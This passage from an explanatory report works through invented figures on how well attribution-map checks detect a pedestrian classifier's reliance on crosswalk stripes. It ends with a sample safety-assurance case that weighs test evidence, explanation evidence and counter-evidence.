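An invented example shows why explanations might help developers more than certifiers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian classifier relies on crosswalk stripes. An explanation-based check raises an alarm for 60% of the classifiers that do, and for 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such classifiers:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
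| Relies on stripes | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Doesn't | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 alarms, 120 are correct, so an alarm raises the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 60%. Of the 800 passes, 80 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance from 20% to 10%.

An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but two in five are false, so it isn't a good reason to scrap the classifier. A pass only halves the chance. Suppose a classifier with the shortcut misses 1 pedestrian in 100 away from crosswalks, and one without it misses 1 in 10,000. Before the check, the average miss rate there is about 1 in 480. After a pass it is

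$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 1 in 920. To bring it down to 1 in 5,000, the classifier would have to pass four such checks with independent errors. Four kinds of heatmap would hardly be independent if they all respond to bright edges.

Developers get more from the same check than a certifier who sees only a pass, because they can repair the faults it finds. They follow up all 200 alarms by painting out the stripes, which clears 80 classifiers and confirms the shortcut in 120. If they repair all 120, the share of classifiers with the shortcut falls from 20% to 8%.

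The value of the check also depends on both of its error rates, which developers can estimate by planting shortcuts in some networks and not in others:

| Faults found | False alarms | Chance of a shortcut after a pass | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The last row describes a check that responds to whatever stands out in the image, as the maps in the watermark study largely did. Its result is worthless even though it finds most of the faults.

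### Two classifiers with the same test results

Suppose two classifiers have each handled 30,000 encounters, nearly all at crosswalks, without missing anyone. One passed the explanation-based check and the other triggered an alarm. With the figures above, the one that passed has a 10% chance of relying on stripes and an average miss rate of about 1 in 920 away from crosswalks. For the one that triggered the alarm, the chance is 60% and the average miss rate is about 1 in 170.

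Equal test results should count equally only for the conditions in the test, where a classifier that relies on a shortcut can score as well as one that doesn't, or better. Clark and colleagues measured how often their networks rated a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. On pictures where the watermark predicted the label, the networks that had learned to use it scored 92.3%, and those trained on evenly spread watermarks scored 88.7%. When the watermark predicted nothing, the scores were 79.0% and 88.6%, respectively. A buyer who had seen only the first test would have chosen the networks that relied on the watermark.

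If the manufacturer had to choose today, it should take the classifier that passed, but it would do better to wait for a short test away from crosswalks. A classifier that relies on stripes has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent encounters there without a miss. If the suspect classifier has no misses, the probability that it relies on stripes drops from 60% to about 7%, which is lower than the other's 10%. The other's probability would drop to 0.6% if it also had no misses, so the manufacturer should test both.

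The troubling explanation therefore affects the decision only until someone tests whether the classifier relies on the suspected feature. It matters for longer if that feature is hard to vary in a test.

### A fragment of an assurance case

An assurance case can be complete without explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents such a case for a pedestrian braking system whose models don't explain their outputs. Yu and colleagues include the running commentary of the driving model SimLingo among the functions they analyse for hazards, so the explanation itself needs assurance.

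When developers use explanations, the format of the safety case can show how much depends on them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to driverless cars. This method adds side claims to justify each step. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of counter-evidence: a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt it.

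The following fragment uses invented figures. It concerns the classifier from the earlier stripe-painting example, which missed 70 more people per 1,000 images when engineers removed the stripes. The developers have since retrained it.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In dry daylight, away from crosswalks, the classifier misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 for long enough to matter |
| Evidence from tests | Two misses in 6,300 independent encounters away from crosswalks; the testers had set a limit of two in advance |
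| Side claim | The encounters match the operating domain in street type, distance, clothing and age |
| Evidence from explanations | Painting out the stripes in 1,000 images now causes 3 additional misses instead of 70 |
| Rebutting counter-evidence | Both misses in the test involved people stepping out from behind parked vans |
| Undercutting counter-evidence | Attribution maps still highlight the stripes in 60 of 200 images |
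| Response | The same maps highlight the stripes in 55 of 200 images for a classifier trained without any crosswalks, so they probably respond to bright edges |
| Remaining doubt | Painted images may differ from real streets; the classifier may use other shortcuts that nobody has suspected; the miss rate near parked vans may exceed the limit |

By the same calculation as before, the 6,300 encounters support the claim with 95% confidence, even without the three rows on stripes. The painting test is why the developers looked for encounters away from crosswalks, and it suggests that retraining worked. It couldn't support the claim alone, because 3 additional misses in 1,000 images are compatible with a true rate of nearly 8 in 1,000.

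Parked vans are the most serious entry. If 400 of the 6,300 encounters involved one, the classifier missed 1 person in 200 in those encounters, five times the limit. The developers can't rely on the average across all encounters, because the car also has the least distance to stop when someone steps out from behind a van. They would have to exclude such encounters from the claim and show that another safeguard, such as the lidar or a lower speed beside parked vans, protects those people.
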